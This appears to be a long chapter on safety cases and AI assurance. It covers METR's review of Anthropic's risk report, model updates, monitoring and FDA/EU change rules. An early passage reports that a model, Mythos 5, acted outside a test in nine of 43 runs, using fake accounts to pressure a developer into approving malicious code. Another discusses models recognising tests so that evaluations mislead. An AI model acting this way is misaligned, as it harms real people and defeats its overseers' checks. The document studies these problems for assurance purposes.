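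METR published its review in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Both judgements can be right, because a model with bad goals may still be too weak to cause a catastrophe, but that reassurance lasts only until the models become more capable.

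Anthropic's report also did not examine an important piece of evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

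AISI published its findings on 4 August. Anthropic claimed in its risk report that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, but it hadn't reviewed the transcripts when it published the report. The claim may still have been correct, since the incident wasn't a catastrophe. But nine bad runs out of 43 are an obvious defeater, and under the rule in Assurance 2.0 the claim would have counted as unsupported until someone read the transcripts.

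### Evidence that outsiders can't see

The public version of Anthropic's report omitted the examples that most worried METR's reviewers. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A public reader would therefore have used too high a value for d in the formula above and been more reassured than someone who had seen all the evidence.

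Withheld evidence has become a bigger problem over time. In 2025, Anthropic made fairly small redactions to its report, and METR judged that they struck a reasonable balance between commercial secrecy and openness. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

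That is a serious reason, because helping competitors move faster could also increase the risk. But the redactions leave readers with METR's conclusion and little means of checking it. Signed evaluation results wouldn't help much here. They could prove that a hidden number was genuine, but METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge which is best without seeing it.

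The hidden evidence was also relevant to Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold.

Cotra (2026), who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and independent scientists could judge both the evidence and the evaluators, who are difficult to judge when they publish only a verdict.

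Some people doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six people from METR nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic has no veto over METR's published risk analysis. These terms are better than those for the October review, but Anthropic could still redact non-public information in November, and METR can't order the company to stop anything.

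### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave well because it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report and notes that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the incident, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about why. One explanation is that training has improved and the other is that newer models are better at recognising tests, but both would produce the same test results.

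If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 tests, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its rate of bad behaviour. But if the model recognised 90% of these as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 show how it acts when it thinks the situation is real, and the upper bound rises to 1%. The tester usually doesn't know which 300 they are. They may also be the least useful tests, because a model can probably recognise a test more easily when it offers an easy chance to do serious harm than when it involves a routine request, such as tidying a spreadsheet.

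Developers can look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but METR warned in 2025 that a model might not need to write down such simple reasoning. Records from real use can help because there is no test to recognise, but they come late and don't include many of the rare situations that matter most.

### Should deployment depend on a safety case?

Because of these problems, researchers disagree about whether safety cases should decide which models companies may use. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule under which a company must, before deploying a model, argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company has to halt development until it answers their concerns.

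Westover thinks that this rule would be inadequate even if auditors could always tell whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Someone could steal a dangerous model, or the method for making one, before its developer tried to deploy it. A developer that waits until a model is dangerous before stopping may also find that stopping takes longer than expected. Rival companies and countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, so the rule does little to help them coordinate. It could even discourage companies from running tests in which a model might misbehave.

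Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could continue as before with the auditors' approval. For now, he prefers simpler rules, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, or a limit on the computing power that companies use for that research. In the longer term, he wants a proper science of risk assessment and an attempt at an international ban until people know how to build powerful AI safely.

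The objection about theft and late braking is a convincing reason not to rely on safety cases alone, but it isn't a reason to exempt companies from writing them. Some assessments already cover more than deployment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A six-month delay is much easier to enforce than a safety case, because an auditor only has to check dates, but it applies equally to harmless and dangerous models.

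Whether auditors would approve dangerous models depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic would have failed on the evidence in METR's October review if companies had to show confidently that their models weren't misaligned, because METR found the evidence far from adequate. It would have passed if auditors had to show that the risk was high, because METR's best guess was that the risk was low. Westover expects commercial pressure to push auditors towards approving models unless they can show that the risk is high. He also recognises that a strict rule could delay the benefits of AI for too long or let an adversary get ahead.

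Safety engineers normally begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, then specify the operating domain and the intended use. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) argues that with a highly capable AI system, these steps quickly run into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the basic theory of goal-directed systems. Long is a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, where AMLAS was developed.

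The AISI incident shows how a boundary can fail. The task was confined to a simulated network, but the model had internet access and could reach real people, whom no description of the test environment mentioned. An engineer can restore the boundary by removing the internet connection, and the safety case can then rest on what the model can reach. An agent whose job requires the internet can't be confined this way, so its developers have to predict what it will try to do, which makes Long's objection much harder to answer.

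Safety cases are still worth requiring because companies will decide whether to train and deploy models with or without them, and without a written argument, outsiders can't tell which assumptions the decision depends on. METR could identify the weak points in Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic had written it down. Westover also agrees that risk assessment should inform the pace of AI development. The evidence so far supports requiring safety cases and letting reviewers use them to stop a model, but it doesn't support treating an accepted safety case as sufficient proof that a dangerous model is safe.

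Voluntary commitments are a weak basis for such a requirement. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that the current version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

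### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models.

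*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

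The law doesn't require a full safety case or state approval before a model's release. A company can satisfy it with a framework and test results, without a structured argument connecting them. The law also covers more than public releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets this and other laws, applies to models it has released and in some cases to internal use, where a model might circumvent oversight.

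SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could make companies more careful, but it could also encourage them to be vague, because a regulator can disprove "the model failed all 50 attack tasks" much more easily than "the risk is low". The state could counter this by insisting on specific claims and evidence for each. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in the frameworks among the choices California must make when implementing the law.

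## Keeping the evidence valid when the model changes

Paterson and colleagues point out that the arguments in a safety case hold only while its stated context holds. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that even a well-constructed safety case "degrades silently" without a way to keep it valid. The case under review argued that Google DeepMind's models can't scheme, meaning they can't pursue hidden goals while evading oversight. It described the models and the tests but not the system DeepMind would deploy, so it was unclear what the argument covered. The reviewers recommend listing the conditions of model version, setting and capability level under which a safety case stops holding.

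### What makes evidence stale

Evidence can become stale in many ways, and each one breaks different links in the chain from need to decision:

| Change | Links that can break | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Measurement, record | The hospital's result of 26% correct alerts belongs to the old weights |
| Corrected data | Measurement, argument | An audit finds oversized boxes in the test labels, so an earlier pass was wrong |
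| Compression | Measurement, record | The compressed detector places its boxes slightly differently |
| New software library | Measurement, record | Different rounding changes some of a language model's answers |
| New sensor | Measurement, argument | The car's images no longer resemble the training images |
| Changed prompt or tool | Requirement, measurement, record | A garden chatbot that can now order plants needs a spending limit |
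| Supplier's silent update | Record, measurement | The record names a model that the supplier no longer runs |
| Shift in users or surroundings | Argument | Sepsis becomes rarer, so a smaller share of alerts is correct |
| Newly found hazard | Requirement, and everything that depends on it | Visitors start using the flower app to choose berries to eat |

Retraining and compression are the easiest changes to notice because they alter the model's hash. A shift in users leaves the hash and signature intact, so the record can look correct even when the assurance argument no longer holds. A newly found hazard can also invalidate the argument at its first step, even if the system has not changed.

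Silent updates are a particular problem for organisations that rent a model. The tender-evaluation system that Lee and colleagues studied gave each bid and the scoring rules to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its evidence came from 200 synthetic tenders. If OpenAI changed the model, those results would come from a system that the government could no longer use. The government can't detect a change by hashing the weights because it doesn't have them. It could negotiate for a fixed version and notice of changes, and resubmit the same tenders every week to look for unusual differences in the scores. A language model's scores can vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the government would first have to measure that variation.

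### Tracing the effects of a new camera

When a team knows about a change, it can use change-impact analysis to work out which evidence depends on the part that changed. For example, the maker of the stop-sign car might fit a new camera with a wider lens and more pixels but leave the detector's weights unchanged.

Paterson and colleagues describe the path that an image takes through such a car. Software evens out the light, removes noise and resizes the image before it reaches the detector. The car then adds any signs it has found to a database of nearby objects, which it uses to decide when to brake. The new camera could affect every step on this path, so the team checks each of its eight pieces of evidence:

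| Evidence | Does it depend on the camera? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brake tests on wet and dry roads | No | Stands |
| Audit of the labels on the training images | No, because the images and labels are the same | Stands |
| Calculation of the detection limits | Yes, through the number of frames per second | Stands if the frame rate is the same, otherwise recalculate |
| Comparison of the training images with the car's own | Yes, directly | Redo |
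| Detector's results on the verification images | Yes, because the old camera took those images | Rerun with new images |
| Fog test | Yes, because the simulation added fog to the old camera's images | Rerun |
| Timing test on the car's computer | Yes, because larger images take longer to resize | Rerun |
| Drive on a closed track | Yes, because it tests the whole car | Rerun |

Two results stand, one needs a quick check and the team has to repeat the other five.

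The wider lens could also cause a fault that a test of the detector alone would miss. If signs appear 10% smaller in the new camera's images but the car still estimates distance with the old camera's settings, it will place a sign 80 metres away at about 89 metres. As with Detector C, average precision wouldn't reveal the error, so the team has to measure position using the new camera and the car's own distance calculation.

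The team could reduce some of the retesting by mounting both cameras on one car and photographing the same signs with each. A non-inferiority test on the paired photographs might justify keeping some of the old results, but only for conditions that appear in those photographs.

An impact analysis can miss dependencies that nobody wrote down. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose giving each learned component a contract that lists its assumptions, such as sensor quality and operating domain, and the expected properties of its output. Engineers would keep versions of the contract and update it along with the model and data. If the detector's contract specified the camera's field of view, engineers could see that the new lens violated it. The paper is a research agenda, so the contracts are still a proposal.

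### Why a small change to a model needs a broad retest

In ordinary software, a programmer who changes a currency-conversion function can trace which parts of the program use it and rerun only their tests. A trained model does not allow this, because the same weights help process every input. An adjustment that corrects the answer for one image can change the answer for another.

A toy detector with two weights shows how this happens. It rates each image from 0 to 1 for redness and for how octagonal the main shape is, multiplies both ratings by 0.6, and adds the results. If the total is at least 0.8, it reports a stop sign. It misses a faded sign, so the developers retrain it on that sign, which changes the weights to 0.63 for redness and 0.75 for shape:

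| Image | Redness | Shape | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stop sign | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Faded stop sign | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Octagonal clock on a shop | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The detector now finds the faded sign, but it also reports the clock as a stop sign. If the developers rerun only the tests for faded signs, they will see an improvement and miss the new false alarm.

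The training step added η = 0.15 times the faded sign's features, a, to the weights. The score of any other image with features x therefore changes by:

η (a · x)

Here a · x means multiplying the matching features of the two images and adding the products. The change is zero only if the images have no features in common. In a deep network, a small step to raise the score h(a) of one image has a similar effect on other images:

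change in h(x) ≈ η ∇h(a) · ∇h(x)

The gradient ∇h measures how much a score would change if each weight changed slightly. A real network may have millions of weights, and developers can't list in advance every image whose gradient overlaps with the gradient for a faded stop sign.

A new version of a model can make new mistakes even if its overall score is unchanged. If the old and new versions both get 9,500 of 10,000 images right, the new version may have corrected 300 mistakes and made 300 new ones. The team should therefore look at every image that only the new version gets wrong, because 300 errors on signs near schools would matter, while the same number scattered across the test set may not matter much.

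After any change to the weights, the safe default is to rerun every test that depends on the model's behaviour. Rerunning stored tests needs little besides computer time, so this is often feasible. However, using the same tests for every release creates a different problem.

### Testing release after release

A test with 95% confidence gives a model that falls just short of the requirement about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tests 20 such releases, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is:

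1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A company that releases a new version every week would reach 20 tests in less than five months. A reviewer who sees only the successful test would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence, so the assurance case should include the failed attempts.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the planned tests. With 20 releases, each test can then have at most a 0.25% chance of passing an inadequate model. For a failure limit of 1%, a zero-failure test at this level needs 597 trials instead of 299. The stricter test also rejects more good models. A model that fails 0.5% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing, down from 22%.

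If the company doesn't know how many releases there will be, it can allow an error rate of 2.5% for the first test and halve that rate for each later one. The total never exceeds 5%, however many releases follow. The first release needs 368 trials without a failure, and the tenth needs 988.

These calculations assume that the developers haven't adapted the model to the test data. Suppose a model with a 2% failure rate gets six of 299 test images wrong. The developers add those six images to the training data, and the next version gets all 299 right. Its failure rate on new images could still be close to 2%, because the added training mostly taught it to get those six images right.

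Collecting fresh images for each release prevents this, but 20 tests of 597 images would need 11,940 labelled images. An independent tester could instead keep one set of 597 images secret and announce only whether each release passed. Until a release passes, the developers learn only that each one failed, so they can't tailor the model to the images. The chance that any of 20 inadequate releases passes is then at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%, even though the tester reuses the same images.

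This guarantee ends with the first pass, because later releases build on a model that the test selected. The developers also don't find out which images the model got wrong, so they need a second set of images to find faults. Any fixed set gradually becomes less representative as roads, cameras and signs change.

### Monitoring a claim in use

Monitoring can reveal changes that happen after the last test. The safety standard UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators for this, which are measurements that each have a threshold and relate to a particular claim. For example, a hospital that claims at least 20% of its sepsis alerts are correct could measure that share each month. If it fell below 20%, the hospital would have to reconsider the claim.

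Accidents and other harms are lagging indicators, because they show a problem only after it has caused damage. A rise in low-confidence detections is a leading indicator, which may give an earlier warning. But frequent checks produce false alarms. A daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 a year, and staff might learn to ignore them. Waiting for a change to persist before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real fault.

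In draft guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists tells hospitals to be particularly vigilant after changes to an AI model, other system updates or the arrival of new scanners. It also recommends sharing audit results across the health service, which could reveal a fault that occurs only once or twice at each hospital.

A model's accuracy can fall while its processor and memory use stay normal, so ordinary computer monitoring isn't enough. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of ways to check and govern models in use. Some systems automatically block a release that misses a safety limit or lacks the required records. But the studies rarely connected live monitoring with the model's history, the people responsible and the evidence of compliance. In an organisation with the same gap, an engineer might fix the problem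 that set off an alarm without anyone rechecking the claim that the model meets its requirements. Few of the studies tested their methods in realistic use over a long period.

### Updating confidence while the car drives

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) connects monitoring directly to a claim. Its example is a detector for traffic cones around roadworks, which found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.7%) in tests before deployment. While the car drives, a monitor examines ten frames at a time and counts a frame as bad if the detector misses at least half of the cones within range.

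Good frames gradually increase belief in the claim that the detector works well, while bad frames immediately turn some of that belief into disbelief. This penalty deliberately departs from ordinary probability, because simply adding nine good frames and one bad one to the earlier test results would raise disbelief only from 4.34% to 4.36%, too small a change to alert anyone.

The researchers tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator. When the detector missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden, belief in the claim fell at once and recovered slowly. A short night scene provided too little evidence to reduce the uncertainty much. These trials show that the calculation responds as intended, but not that it gives useful warnings on real roads.

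The published monitor also has two flaws that would matter in use. It counts a frame with no cones as a good frame, so at 30 frames a second, an hour on an empty road would add 108,000 successes to a claim about finding cones. It would also record no bad frames if the detector missed two of five cones in every frame, even though the detector would be finding only 60% of them. The team could fix both flaws by ignoring empty frames and scoring each cone separately.

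Knowing the right answer is harder, because the simulator records where each cone is but a real car would need another sensor or a person to check. Herd and Heinemann also treat successive groups of frames as independent, an assumption they hope to relax.

### New hazards in a prostate cancer system

A monitor detects only the problems that someone has chosen to measure. To find new hazards, people have to study how staff use the system. For example, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes the introduction of Paige Prostate at three sites in Britain's National Health Service. The software helps pathologists find cancer in biopsy slides and has regulatory approval in the US and the UK. Pathologists used it in 1,049 of the study's 1,613 cases.

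The hospitals introduced the software in four phases, starting with a baseline without AI. In the next two phases, pathologists made their own diagnosis and locked their report before seeing the software's output. They then recorded any important disagreement and resolved it before authorising the diagnosis. This let them find errors in the software before they relied on it.

Researchers also mapped the hospitals' diagnostic work and analysed what could go wrong at each step. They found new hazardous events arising from the deployment and wrote a safety case for the software in use. Testing the model on good slides can't show, for instance, whether a result might reach the wrong patient's record or whether a busy pathologist will look less carefully after the software reports no cancer. The two phases with locked reports couldn't measure the second effect either, because the pathologists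 had already made their diagnosis.

Each new hazard needs its own requirement and evidence, so the hospitals' safety case has to cover the staff and the workflow as well as the model. The original test results may still be correct, but they are only part of the evidence the safety case needs.

### Assurance cases that change with the system

According to Herd and Heinemann, Ewen Denney and colleagues first presented the idea of dynamic safety cases in 2015. In a dynamic case, new evidence can strengthen a claim, weaken it or reopen it during the system's life.

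Lee and colleagues offer an argument pattern for model updates whose top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". A team using the pattern supports this claim by showing that it followed a change procedure, that the new version is as safe as the old one, and that live indicators stay within limits set in advance. A record shows who approved the updated case.

The pattern requires "no statistically significant degradation" between versions. This has the same weakness as the garden's original blur test, so a non-inferiority test would be better. The team should also compare each release with the version it originally approved, not just with the previous release. If each release may be one percentage point worse than the last, ten acceptable releases could lower accuracy from 95% to 85%. Lee and colleagues used a different pattern in their tender case study, so this one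 remains untested.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes that software do more of the updating. After a change, the framework would classify each goal in the assurance case as valid, invalid or uncertain, much like the results in the camera example. Each goal would also have an estimate of the work needed to replace its evidence, so the team could plan what to do first.

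So far, they have built only the part for use before deployment. They tried it on an example robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. One tool checks whether a mathematical model of the robot follows rules about its behaviour, and another calculates probabilities, such as the chance of entering a forbidden area. When an engineer changes and saves the second tool's list of requirements, a plug-in reruns the calculations and rewrites the matching argument in GSN. As described, the plug-in responds only to changes in that list, so changing only the robot model could leave an outdated argument in place.

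Automatic updates can also preserve mistakes. One requirement is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into Caution mode. The formula is:

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

F means "at some point", so the formula requires only that the robot will, with certainty, be in Caution mode at least once during warning-level radiation. A robot that reacted to the first warning and ignored the second could satisfy it. The plug-in would copy the result into each new version of the argument, but someone would still have to notice that the formula doesn't match the requirement.

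The robot's safety controller has only a few modes and explicit rules. The researchers leave learned components, which are much harder to verify formally, to future work.

### Pre-approved changes in the United States

Regulators also have to decide which changes need a new review. Requiring one for every update would discourage manufacturers from fixing faults, but allowing all updates without review would make the original approval nearly meaningless.

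The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing submission for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

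A plan for a sepsis model might allow yearly retraining on adult patients, provided that the new version meets fixed performance limits when tested on patients whose records the developers haven't used. Extending the model to children would fall outside this plan. An important advantage for assurance is that the manufacturer has to choose the tests before it sees the results. To reduce the risk of a model passing by chance, the plan should also specify how many attempts the manufacturer may make and when it must replace the test data.

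FDA guidance doesn't create legally enforceable responsibilities, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out. A manufacturer can choose not to submit a plan, but then it can't use one to avoid new submissions for later changes.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to many more kinds of system, including software that ranks job applicants. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a change after release is a "substantial modification" if the original assessment didn't foresee or plan for it and the change either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. If another company makes the modification, that company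 takes over the provider's legal duties.

As an exception, changes to systems that continue to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. This resembles the FDA's approach, but the EU rule includes planned changes in the original conformity assessment, while the FDA reviews a separate plan within the marketing submission. Under either system, a manufacturer has a reason to describe future changes broadly. "Retraining to improve performance" could cover almost anything, so a useful description specifies the data, the tests and the limits.

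These EU rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the AI Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

Some ordinary changes are hard to classify as substantial or not. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer whose staff use the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for shortlisting applicants. The weights, the code and the model's hash stay the same, but different people get interviews. Another retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications and find that accuracy has shifted between demographic groups. Schnurr wants official guidance to include examples of changes that do and don't count as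 substantial.

Under EU guidance on product rules, manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This works well when a manufacturer changes a product's camera but not its brakes. After retraining a model, however, manufacturers usually have to run the tests again to show that some part of its behaviour is unaffected.

Neither a plan for one device nor a rule about one system fully covers products that depend on each other. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second system raises alerts sooner for patients whom the first rates as high-risk. Suppose the second system catches 90% of deteriorations in high-risk patients and 70% in the rest. If the first system rates 60% of the patients who later deteriorate as high-risk, the second catches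 82% of deteriorations overall. If an update to the first system lowers that 60% to 45%, the overall rate falls to 79%, even though the second system is unchanged.

*On undesired emergent behaviors in compound prostate cancer detection systems* (2023) measured a similar effect in software that first outlines the prostate on a scan and then looks for cancer. The cancer detector's AUROC was 0.84 with perfect outlines but 0.78 with outlines from the better of two automatic programs, even though those outlines scored about 90% on a standard measure of overlap.

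The hospital in Schnurr's example would therefore have to test its systems together whenever either one is updated. It buys them from different companies, and the supplier of the first may not know that the second uses its ratings. The hospital needs contracts that require advance notice of updates, and enough recent patient records to run the combined test before the new version goes live.
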